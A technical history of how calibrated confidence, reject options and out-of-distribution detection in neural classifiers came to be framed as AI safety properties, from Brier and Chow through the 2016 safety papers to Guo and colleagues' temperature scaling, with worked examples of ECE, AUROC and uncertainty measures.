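# How well-calibrated confidence came to be framed as an AI safety property

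## What calibrated confidence means and how it is measured

A system that attaches probabilities to its answers has calibrated confidence when those probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Weather forecasters worked with this idea early in the twentieth century. In the 1950s, engineers who built machines for reading printed characters developed a related idea, that a machine could refuse to answer. Between 2016 and 2019, machine-learning researchers drew on both ideas to argue that any system that acts in the world will sometimes be wrong, so a safe one should signal when an error is likely and let a human or a more cautious procedure take over. Calibration became a common way to express that requirement in numbers.

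A primer on AI safety from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the goal as building systems that "know what they don't know". A chatbot could display a confidence score next to each answer, or a self-driving vehicle could sound an alarm in a scenario it cannot handle. Whether such a score is trustworthy depends on how the system produces it and how people check it.

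### From raw scores to a confidence

Most of the early work concerned classifiers, programs that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function converts the logits into values that look like probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

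softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax function converts a network's raw scores into values that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For example, if a network computes raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the classes cat, dog and fox when given a picture, the softmax turns them into roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the largest value, here cat. Researchers commonly treat that value, called the maximum softmax probability, as the network's confidence in its answer.

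There is some justification for reading the softmax output as a probability. Developers usually train classifiers by minimising the negative log likelihood, a penalty that grows as the network assigns a lower probability to the true class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the standard result that, in expectation, only the true probabilities of the classes minimise this penalty. But a network trained on a limited set of examples may not reach them. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that developers already optimise against penalties of this kind and their models still often produce uncalibrated probabilities. The exponential in the softmax also means that small changes in the logits can change the output a lot. In the example, raising the score for cat from 2 to 3 raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.84. Hendrycks and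 Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed many of the high confidences on wrong answers to this feature of the softmax. The softmax output is therefore at best an estimate of a probability, and the only way to tell whether it is a good one is to compare it with how often the network has been right.

### Calibration, the reliability diagram and the two error measures

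Write Y for the true class, Ŷ for the network's answer and P̂ for its confidence. In the definition that Guo and colleagues use, the network is perfectly calibrated when

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

In words: among all the cases where the confidence equals p, the share of correct answers is also p.

A single prediction cannot show whether confidence is well calibrated. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of one prediction made with 0.7 confidence, which is off by 0.3 if the answer is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Ten predictions at 0.7 with seven right, however, make a perfectly calibrated set. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with the UK Met Office's old explanation of its rain forecasts. One dry day does not refute an 80% forecast, because the forecast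 only makes a claim about "a long run of days" with that forecast.

The definition also covers only the top class. Silva Filho and colleagues call this confidence calibration and warn that it is much weaker than requiring the whole list of probabilities to be right, a difference later authors have not always recognized. Lane adds that the stronger requirement could matter in safety-critical uses, where the right action may depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. For example, a skin-lesion classifier could be right in 70% of the cases where it gives "benign" a probability of 0.7 and still badly misstate the chance that a lesion is a melanoma.

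Because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, few answers share exactly the same value. Researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare two averages for each bin Bₘ: acc(Bₘ), the share of its answers that are right, and conf(Bₘ), their mean confidence. A reliability diagram plots acc(Bₘ) against conf(Bₘ). A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. The method dates back at least to 1920, when the American forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck published a table, reprinted by Silva Filho and colleagues, that groups 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were a little low. Guo and colleagues point out that the basic diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds.

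Two summary numbers condense the diagram. Guo and colleagues credit both to Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. With n answers in M bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

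ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

MCE = maxₘ |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 60 of them at confidence 0.9 and 40 at 0.6.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, and the MCE is 0.1. All the calibration error is in the high-confidence answers, which a user would be most inclined to accept unchecked, and the ECE is lower than the MCE because it averages in the other answers. Guo and colleagues recommend the MCE for high-risk applications for this sort of reason, although they use ECE as their main measure.

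Both numbers depend on the choice of bins, which makes them less reliable than their formulas suggest. Suppose a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds 20 answers at 0.65, of which 15 are right, and 20 at 0.75, of which 13 are right. Confidence is 0.1 too low in the first group and 0.1 too high in the second. Together, though, the groups have a mean confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.7, so the bin contributes zero error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) lists this failure to detect some forms of miscalibration, along with a strong sensitivity to the number of bins. Lane notes that even a perfectly calibrated system can score above zero by chance on a finite set of cases. His review counts 82 calibration metrics, many of them designed to fix such faults. Even so, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes ECE as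 the most common measure for language models, and uses a variant that picks the number of bins from the data.

### Calibration belongs to a population of cases

Calibration is defined over a population of cases, so the same network can be calibrated on one population and not on another. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) makes this explicit by defining expected calibration error (ECE) as a function of both the predictor and the distribution from which the cases come.

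Suppose half of a classifier's answers at confidence 0.8 concern sharp photographs and half concern blurred ones. If 95% of the answers about sharp photographs and 65% of those about blurred ones are right, its overall accuracy is 80%, so it is calibrated at that confidence level. If the same classifier is then used where every photograph is blurred, only 65% of its answers at confidence 0.8 will be right.

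Researchers call data in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, as ordinary test sets do. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use. In the extreme case, the system receives an out-of-distribution input, one from a different source, such as random noise or an object that belongs to none of its classes. Much of the calibration literature does not cover these situations. Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data all follow one distribution. Silva Filho and colleagues restrict their survey to classifiers used in the setting where they were calibrated, allowing only for changes in how common each class is or how serious each mistake is. A low ECE on a test set is evidence about cases like those in the test set, and extending it to a road or a hospital ward requires assuming that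 the cases there are similar.

### Ranking answers is a different matter

People also use confidence to sort answers, with the doubtful ones at the bottom of the pile. For that purpose the size of the numbers is irrelevant and only their order counts. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of the right answers scores above it and what share of the wrong ones does. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the area a simpler meaning. If S is the score of a randomly chosen right answer and E the score of a randomly chosen wrong one, then

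AUROC = P(S > E),

with ties counting as half. A score that carries no information gets 0.5, and one that puts every right answer above every wrong one gets 1.

The 100 answers from the table show that a confidence score can do well on ECE and poorly on AUROC. There are 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which makes 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 768 pairs and ties in 960. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62. Relabeling every 0.9 as 0.8 lowers the ECE from 0.06 to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.62, because the order of the answers has not changed. Giving all 100 answers a confidence of 0.72 also makes the ECE zero, because 72 of them are right, but it lowers the AUROC to 0.5. That score is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the errors. A score can also rank right answers well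 above wrong ones while every confidence value is far too high.

### Older roots

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau sought a way to grade forecasters that would not encourage them to forecast something other than what they expected. His score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened (1 for the class that occurred, 0 for the others) and averages over occasions. It ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 2. In his example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone with no skill who forecast a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. That constant forecast is perfectly calibrated on those ten occasions, but Brier noted that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are.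 He wrote that the most useful forecasts generally lie near 0 or 1. His score rewards both calibration and decisiveness, so it does not measure calibration directly.

The option of declining to answer comes from machine reading. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the recognition of badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then worked out the general relation between errors and rejections. Chow's rule, as stated in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), rejects a case when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of λ. Answering with probability p of being right has an expected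 loss of 1 − p, so rejecting is better when 1 − p exceeds λ, or when p is below 1 − λ. If the loss from sending a character to a clerk is a fifth of the loss from misreading it, the machine should answer only when p is above 0.8.

The two histories meet here because the threshold of 0.8 makes sense only if a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of classifiers for remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, give two reasons to reject a case. It may be ambiguous, because the classes overlap or the model fits them badly in that region, or it may be novel, meaning too unlike the training data. Chow's rule addresses ambiguity, but it helps with novelty only if the classifier's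 probabilities happen to drop on unfamiliar inputs.

Neural networks seemed well suited to such rules in 2005, when *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, training each model on 4,000 cases. Boosted trees and support vector machines, both popular at the time, pushed their probabilities away from 0 and 1, while naive Bayes classifiers pushed theirs towards the extremes. The small neural networks of the day followed the diagonal of the reliability diagram without correction, and corrections sometimes made them slightly worse. The diagrams make every method look a little better than it should, because they show only its best-calibrated variant for each problem. Caruana also presented early results to the American Meteorological Society in January 2005, taking the work back to the forecasters'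 own field. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that much deeper networks were overconfident.

By then researchers had begun to use confidence scores for three safety purposes. The first is deferral, in which the system passes a doubtful case to a human, as Chow's machine would pass a smudged character to a clerk. The second is fallback, in which a cautious behaviour or backup system takes over when confidence is low, for instance when a car's camera software cannot identify what is ahead. The third is error detection, which uses the score to separate the system's wrong answers from its right ones. This can work if the scores rank answers well, even when the probabilities are inaccurate.

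## 2016: Recognising one's own ignorance becomes an AI safety problem

During 2016 researchers began to describe these uses of confidence as a safety matter. One came to the idea through safety engineering, a group from several laboratories through accidents on unfamiliar data, and a doctoral student at Cambridge through Bayesian statistics, which uses probabilities to represent what a model has not yet learnt. They all wanted a signal that an answer might be wrong, and Hendrycks and Gimpel then measured how well an ordinary network's confidence could provide one. A correct probability, a score that ranks errors below right answers and an alarm for inputs unlike the training data are different signals, but researchers often asked for more than one at once.

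### The reject option as a way to fail safely

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) began with a definition from the general literature on risk, in which making a system safer means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, as with a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which leaves the probabilities partly or wholly unknown. It differs from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or chance.

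Varshney, who worked at IBM, argued that standard machine learning deals only with risk. Developers pick the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. That average can be misleading if the examples come from a different source than the cases the model is used on. Even examples from the right source may leave out large regions of possible cases, where the model's answers depend entirely on assumptions built into the learning method. An average is also a poor guide to how a system will perform on a hospital's handful of patients. These problems matter a lot in medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, but not much for a streaming service that picks a compression level every few seconds, because it has plenty of data and its mistakes do little harm.

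Varshney drew on the philosophers of risk Möller and Hansson, who had sorted engineers' safety measures into four categories. Designers can remove a hazard, as when they keep hydrogen out of an airship. They can add a margin of strength, use procedures such as audits, or make a system "safe fail", so that it stays safe when it stops working, like an electrical fuse or the dead man's switch on a train. Varshney put the reject option in this last category. When a model cannot answer reliably, it flags the case for a human operator to examine. Varshney thus treated as a safety measure a technique that Chow had justified on grounds of cost.

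However, Varshney also saw a problem with the usual trigger. Classifiers are least confident near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and most confident far from it. This makes sense where there are many training examples, because the boundary runs through the region where the classes overlap, but much less sense where there are none.

Suppose a classifier separates two species of fish by length. It was trained on fish between 30 and 60 cm long, its boundary lies at 45 cm, and the gap between the two raw scores grows by 0.2 with each centimetre from the boundary. For a 50 cm fish the gap is 1, which the softmax turns into a confidence of 73%. For a 90 cm fish the gap is 9 and the confidence is 99.99%, although the training data included no fish of that size and this one may belong to neither species. A rule that rejects low-confidence predictions would accept this one.

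For this reason Varshney advised against using the usual trigger for human review in sparse regions and proposed that a human always examine a case with a rare combination of features. He tested none of this, and the rule is easier to apply to a loan application with twenty fields than to a photograph. Nearly every photograph is a unique combination of pixel values, so someone would first have to define which photographs resemble the training set.

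*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) extended the argument to robots, cars and power grids, and added that human review takes time, so it suits only applications with long enough time scales. A system that acts within milliseconds can only use something like a dead man's switch, which stops operations in a reasonable way. The same confidence score might therefore have to trigger either deferral to a person or an automatic fallback.

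### Confident errors on unfamiliar data

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), published in June by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, put the problem on the agenda of AI safety research. The paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and sets out five research problems. One is robustness to distributional change, which this report calls distribution shift. Even a system with the right goal can act badly if its training data did not prepare it for the situation. In the paper's running example, an imaginary cleaning robot that learnt to clean factory floors uses the same harsh materials in an office, or tries to wash the office pets with soap.

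Amodei and colleagues compared this with people flying an aeroplane or looking after children for the first time. They wrote that a key skill, and often a rare one, is "to recognize our own ignorance" instead of assuming that old habits will carry over. They noted that speech recognition software trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its wrong answers, which some of them had seen in their own work. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute (Conn 2016, *Transcript*), Amodei said that this brittleness, with accented as well as noisy speech, was part of what drew him to safety.

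"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a medical classifier that could make a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. Sending only low-confidence cases to a doctor would not catch this error. The paper also describes an agent that overloads a power grid because it is wrongly certain that a region needs more electricity. Safeguards can fail in the same way. If a vehicle uses a trained vision model to check that its route is clear, the check may fail without warning in unfamiliar scenes.

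In the formal version of the problem, a model trains on cases from a distribution p₀ and then works on cases from a distribution p*, which may be different. Amodei and colleagues wanted the model to often perform well on p* and to know when it is performing badly, ideally so that it can take a conservative action or ask a human. Whether a model knows when it is performing badly on p* is hard to verify by measuring calibration, because comparing confidence with accuracy requires labelled examples, and developers usually have many from p₀ but few or none from p*.

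One remedy is to reweight the training data to resemble the new conditions. Suppose blurred photographs make up 10% of the training set but 50% of the photographs in use. Each blurred photograph would then count 5 times and each sharp one about 0.56 times. If the classifier gets 30% of blurred photographs and 4% of sharp ones wrong, reweighting raises the estimated error rate from 6.6% to 17%. But if only one training photograph in 10,000 is blurred, the estimate depends on a few images that each count 5,000 times, and if none are blurred, reweighting cannot help. The method also assumes that the same input has the same chance of belonging to each class in both settings. Amodei and colleagues objected that this assumption is very strong and cannot be tested, so it could itself lead to silent failures.

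They were more interested in a second approach, which estimates a model's error rate from unlabelled data. In its simplest form, two classifiers choose between two classes, each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

If the two classifiers agree on 82% of cases and are better than chance, their accuracy a must be 0.9, and calculating this requires no correct labels. This approach could in principle cope with very large shifts in the data, because the model only has to produce a high estimate of its own error, even if it answers badly. Its weak point is the assumption that the classifiers make errors independently. If blur misleads both in the same way, they will keep agreeing while both are wrong.

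Amodei and colleagues considered it largely unexplored what a system should do once it detects that its inputs differ from its training data. It could ask a human, but when the output is complex it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time. Control engineers already had methods for keeping a system within reach of a known safe region, but as far as Amodei and colleagues knew, no one had combined these with methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. An agent that can act might also gather better evidence, for instance by moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room. Other open questions they listed included how to maintain uncertainty on new distributions when the training data are finite, and how to detect that a model's basic assumptions are wrong.

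The paper mentions calibration only in passing, in a reference to earlier work on complex outputs and, more revealingly, in a suggested experiment. The experiment is to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that it gives well-calibrated results on other test sets, such as noisy and accented speech, without doing worse on the original data. The recogniser may transcribe the difficult recordings badly, as long as its confidence falls along with its accuracy. Because the experiment tests calibration on data unlike the training data, a recogniser with an ECE of zero on clean speech could still fail completely.

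The posts announcing the paper stated the requirement loosely. Christiano and Brockman, in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), asked for image classifiers that indicate "appropriate uncertainty" on new kinds of images. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, asked for a system that recognises when its environment is very different from the one it trained in, and behaves robustly there. A simple alarm that attached no probability to any answer would partly meet Olah's wording. The OpenAI wording seems to require a number, though neither post defined what would make the uncertainty appropriate.

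### Gal's case for model uncertainty

Gal's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), offered a practical way to produce such a number. Its opening chapter, *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, includes a section on AI safety. Gal was concerned with models that learn from labelled examples and could endanger life by getting an answer wrong, as in the misdiagnosis that Amodei's group had described. He distinguished this view of the field from work on agents that learn by trial and error and might exploit flaws in their reward. To explain what models trained on labelled examples lack, he imagined a website that identifies dog breeds from photographs. If a user uploads a picture of a cat, the site should be able to return a breed, but with a warning that the picture lies outside its training data.

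The section then describes settings in which people might act on a model's answer. In the medical example, a physician relies on an expert who reads a patient's scans with the help of a cancer detector. If a scan is unlike any in its training data, the detector could make an unreasonable suggestion and bias the expert. With a measure of the model's confidence, the expert would know when the system "is essentially guessing at random". The expert examines every scan anyway, so the confidence measure does not determine which ones the expert sees.

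In vehicles, by contrast, a machine uses the output. The software that identifies objects passes its results to higher-level rules for steering and braking, so a misidentified object can lead to a wrong driving decision. Gal cited the fatal crash in which a driver-assistance system did not distinguish the white side of a trailer from a bright sky. He suggested that a vision component able to identify its own uncertainty about such a scene could alert the driver to take over. He did not show that uncertainty would have been high in that scene or that the driver would have had time to respond, and the proposal depends on both.

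His remaining cases were high-frequency trading, where one unusual command could cause a disaster, and critical systems such as nuclear plants. Developers can formally verify a rule-based program before they release it, but not a learned model. Gal proposed treating uncertain outputs as special cases. The system could pass them to a human, or a fast model could handle most inputs and leave the uncertain ones to a slower, more elaborate model. Neither remedy suits high-frequency trading very well, because both take time. Varshney and Alemzadeh thought that only an automatic stop would work in settings of this sort.

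Gal argued that developers could not simply use the softmax output for these purposes. A trained network is one of many functions that fit the training data about equally well, and its softmax output does not reflect how much the others disagree with it. These functions tend to agree where there are data and can diverge where there are none. In the fish example, another network might match the first one between 30 and 60 cm but give a 90 cm fish only a 0.01% chance of belonging to the species that the first network chose at 99.99%. Averaging the two gives about 50%, which much better describes what the training data establish about that fish.

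Gal's method for measuring uncertainty relies on dropout, a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step to keep it from memorising its examples. Gal left dropout on after training, ran the same input through the network many times with different units missing, and used the spread of the answers as the measure of uncertainty. He showed mathematically that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all the networks that the data allow, weighted by how plausible each is. The method could be applied to any network trained with dropout without changing the network, but each answer required running it many times.

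He illustrated the possible results with a classifier for dogs and cats. The table gives two measures, in bits, for his three cases. Predictive entropy measures the uncertainty in the averaged answer. Mutual information is that entropy minus the average entropy of the individual runs, so it measures only the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between runs. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

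| Probability of "dog" in repeated runs | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 every time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 every time | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in half the runs, 0 in the other half | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A blurry picture that could be either animal might produce the middle row, and a picture of something the network was never trained on might produce the bottom one. The averaged confidence is 0.5 in both. That confidence could be perfectly calibrated and still not distinguish the two, because calibration doesn't depend on where the doubt comes from. A rule that sends every case below 0.8 to a human would treat them the same, which may be fine for the patient or the passenger. But a developer needs to tell them apart to know whether more training data would help.

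Gal said that the uncertainty his method produces is not calibrated. Its scale depends on modelling choices and can differ between datasets. In one of his examples, a model that predicts a quantity gives a test case a standard deviation of 5. If nearly all the validation cases (examples held back from training) have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, the model is very uncertain about this one. If most are between 10 and 15, it is fairly confident. He recommended comparing each case with the validation set and reporting its percentile. The percentile shows how uncertain the model is about a case relative to the others, but not how likely its answer is to be wrong.

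The evidence he collected from early users of the method is also about ranking. Kendall and Cipolla, who estimated a car's position from a photograph, found that uncertainty rose with the error in position. Kampffmeyer and colleagues labelled the pixels of aerial and satellite-style images of cities, and their accuracy rose when they removed the most uncertain pixels. Both results are encouraging for error detection, but a ranking does not show how often the system fails at a given level of uncertainty, which an engineer would also need to know to decide when a car should hand control to its driver.

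### What plain softmax confidence could detect

In October, Hendrycks and Gimpel asked how useful the maximum softmax probability was on its own, without special training or repeated runs. Like Amodei's group, whom they cited, they were concerned that a diagnostic model might confidently classify difficult cases that it should flag. They distinguished two tasks for the score: separating a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones on an ordinary test set, and separating ordinary test inputs from inputs that come from somewhere else.

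The score was unreliable as a probability. A network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 92% on letters in printed typefaces. Even on genuine digits, its wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%.

The same score worked much better for sorting right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the results for MNIST and for two collections of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100. The last column gives the AUROC for this sorting as a percentage, where guessing would score 50.

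| Test set | Share of answers wrong | Average confidence when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 86% | 97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 80% | 93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 87 |

The AUROC was high even though the wrong answers had high confidence, because the right answers usually had even higher confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that a confidence score is misleading on its own but useful when compared with the scores for other examples.

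AUROC doesn't take into account how rare errors are, so even at 97, most flagged answers can be correct. The MNIST network got 169 of 10,000 digits wrong. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of those errors and also flags 5% of the right answers. A clerk would then receive about 640 digits, of which only about 150 would be wrong, and 17 errors would still get through. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported a measure that reflects the share of flagged answers that are wrong, averaged over possible thresholds. For MNIST it was 48%, a large improvement on the 1.7% for random flagging, but about half the alarms would still be false on average.

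Results on inputs from other sources varied more. The score separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of outdoor and indoor scenes with an AUROC of 95, digits from random noise with 90, and digits from typeface letters with 85. The weakest result came from a program that labels each word of a text with its part of speech. It had trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, and its confidence distinguished newspaper text from weblog text with an AUROC of only 61. Its average confidence on the weblog words was 93%. For tweets, whose style is further from a newspaper's, the AUROC was 80.

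Hendrycks and Gimpel marked the weblogs as unusually close to the training data, which helps explain the low score. But a deployed system may well meet data that differ only slightly from its training data, and the detector performed worst on such data. Still, the score of 61 measures how well the detector told the sources apart, not how well it caught errors. If the program labels a word from a weblog correctly, high confidence is appropriate and the detector shouldn't flag it.

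Another of their experiments shows how different the two tasks can be. Background noise such as traffic or conversation barely raised the error rate of a network that identifies speech sounds, from 29.69% to 30.43%. The network's softmax confidence separated clean speech from noisy or Chinese speech with an average AUROC of 80. Adding a component that reconstructs the input and learns to tell normal examples from abnormal ones raised the average to 97. The component had the advantage of training on recordings with artificial noise, though not the kinds of noise in the test. But most of the noisy recordings it detected would not have led to extra mistakes.

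### Matching the signal to the safety measure

By December at least one group treated calibration and behaviour under domain shift as separate properties. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed an alternative to Gal's method in which several networks train separately and their predictions are combined. It tested calibration using penalties such as the Brier score, and separately tested whether a network "knows what it knows" under domain shift.

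The distinction matters because different safety measures need different signals, and each signal needs its own kind of test.

| Signal | Safety measure that depends on it | What a test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | Deferring a case when the expected loss from an error exceeds the cost of a human check | Right answers for cases like those in use |
| Useful ranking | Sending the most doubtful cases to people who can check a fixed number | Right answers for cases like those in use |
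| Alarm for unfamiliar inputs | Switching to a fallback outside the conditions the system trained for | Inputs from other sources, and a decision about which sources count as unfamiliar |

A clinic whose doctors can recheck 50 scans a day doesn't need correct probabilities, only a ranking that identifies the 50 most doubtful scans. But if a new scanner causes 200 wrong diagnoses a day, the doctors will still recheck 50, and the ranking won't show that errors have increased. Correct probabilities would show the increase, provided they stayed correct on images from the new scanner. An alarm for unusual images might also reveal the problem, but it could go off for a scanner whose images look odd without causing errors.

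Amodei's group asked for calibration on difficult speech, a way to predict when an input is too novel, and a model that could detect when it was performing badly. Gal offered rankings and alarms, as did Hendrycks and Gimpel, who left to future work a detector that would also give the probability that an answer is correct. Varshney accepted ordinary confidence as a trigger only where training examples are plentiful. None of these four texts bases its case for safety on calibration measured on an ordinary test set.

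## 2017: Calibration of deep networks is given a safety rationale

The safety arguments of 2016 relied more on ranking uncertain cases and flagging unusual inputs than on calibration. In 2017, Guo and colleagues at Cornell University added calibration to these arguments. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of deep networks on ordinary test sets and justified the measurement with two cases in which misleading confidence could hurt someone.

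### A car and a doctor

In the first case, a self-driving car uses a neural network to detect pedestrians and other obstructions. If the network cannot confidently predict whether there is an obstruction, "the car should rely more on the output of other sensors for braking". In the second, a network diagnoses disease, and "control should be passed on to human doctors" when its confidence is low. Gal and Amodei's group had written about similar cases a year earlier, but Guo and colleagues do not cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". For the two cases, they cite an engineering paper on driving and a 2012 article on calibrating predictions for personalised medicine.

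"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" concluded that a network should provide a calibrated confidence along with each answer. This follows fairly directly for a self-driving car, because its braking software has to weigh one sensor against another. Suppose the camera network puts the chance of a clear road at 95% and the radar puts it at 30%. If the two sensors make independent errors, and a clear road and a blocked one were equally likely beforehand, the combined chance of a clear road is 89%. But if the camera's 95% answers are right only 80% of the time, the correct figure is 63%, and the car would be far too confident that it could keep driving.

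The step is weaker for the clinic, because a calibrated network may not give low confidence to its wrong diagnoses. If it gave every patient the same confidence, like the earlier system that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.72, the clinic would refer either every patient or none.

Guo and colleagues tested networks on general photographs, bird species, house numbers from Google Street View, news articles and film reviews, but not on driving or medical tasks. The dataset closest to driving contains photographs of cars, which the network has to sort into 196 classes.

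### More accurate and more overconfident

The paper's best-known comparison uses the CIFAR-100 photographs to test LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, against a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016. The last column gives the maximum calibration error (MCE).

| Network | Answers wrong | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 44.92% | 4.85% | 10.25% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 27.83% | 16.53% | 35.5% |

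LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet's accuracy was about 72%, but its average confidence was substantially higher. Guo and colleagues wrote that they discovered this "with great surprise", because small networks had done well in Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's 2005 comparison. That comparison also differed in covering only two-class problems.

The ResNet's 16.53% was the highest ECE among the 19 pairs of network and dataset that they tested. Most pairs fell between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the two designs differed little, at 3.02% for LeNet and 4.6% for the ResNet. Two pairs had an ECE below 1%, but those networks got only 2% to 3% of their answers wrong, so their confidence could not exceed their accuracy by much. The tests show that overconfidence was common in networks of that period and severe in some. LeNet's lower ECE doesn't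 make it the safer choice, since it was wrong on almost half of the CIFAR-100 photographs.

### Suspected causes

Guo and colleagues then varied individual features of their networks. Making a ResNet deeper or wider substantially raised its ECE on CIFAR-100, even where it reduced the error rate. Batch normalization, which steadies the signals inside a network so that it trains faster, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Developers were also using much less weight decay, a penalty on large weights, than they once had. Reducing weight decay made the 110-layer ResNet worse calibrated, while increasing it kept improving ECE well past the point of best accuracy.

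They traced the pattern to the negative log likelihood, the penalty that training minimises. A large network eventually classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, but it can still lower the penalty by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the true class from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. The extra confidence lowers the penalty on the training set, where nearly all the answers are right, but does harm on new photographs, where many are wrong. In one training run, the ResNet's error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities deteriorated and its penalty on the same images got worse.

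Guo and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim causality" and called large networks and weak regularization (techniques such as weight decay) "closely related" to miscalibration. In their conclusion, they wrote more boldly of "strong effects". Their experiments show that changing these features changed the ECE of particular networks on CIFAR-100, but not that the same features explain why the networks of 2017 as a group were worse calibrated than those of 2005.

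### Temperature scaling

The paper also offered a remedy, which its authors adapted from an older method for two-class problems, Platt scaling. Temperature scaling works in four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then leave its weights alone.
2. Run the network on a labelled validation set and record the logits z for each example.
3. Find the positive number T, the temperature, for which softmax(z/T) gives the lowest negative log likelihood on those examples.
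4. Divide the logits of every new case by the same T before applying the softmax.

The new confidence is

q̂ = maxₖ softmax(z/T)ₖ.

In the earlier picture, the raw scores were 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. With T = 1 the scores don't change, and the confidence in "cat" is 0.67. With T = 2 the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.51. With T = 0.5 it rises to 0.87. A temperature above 1 therefore corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest, so the answer is always "cat" and accuracy stays the same. Histogram binning, an older method that replaces each score with a value fitted for its bin, can change the answers, and it raised the ResNet's error rate on CIFAR-100 from 27.83% to 34.78%.

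| Dataset | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.83% |
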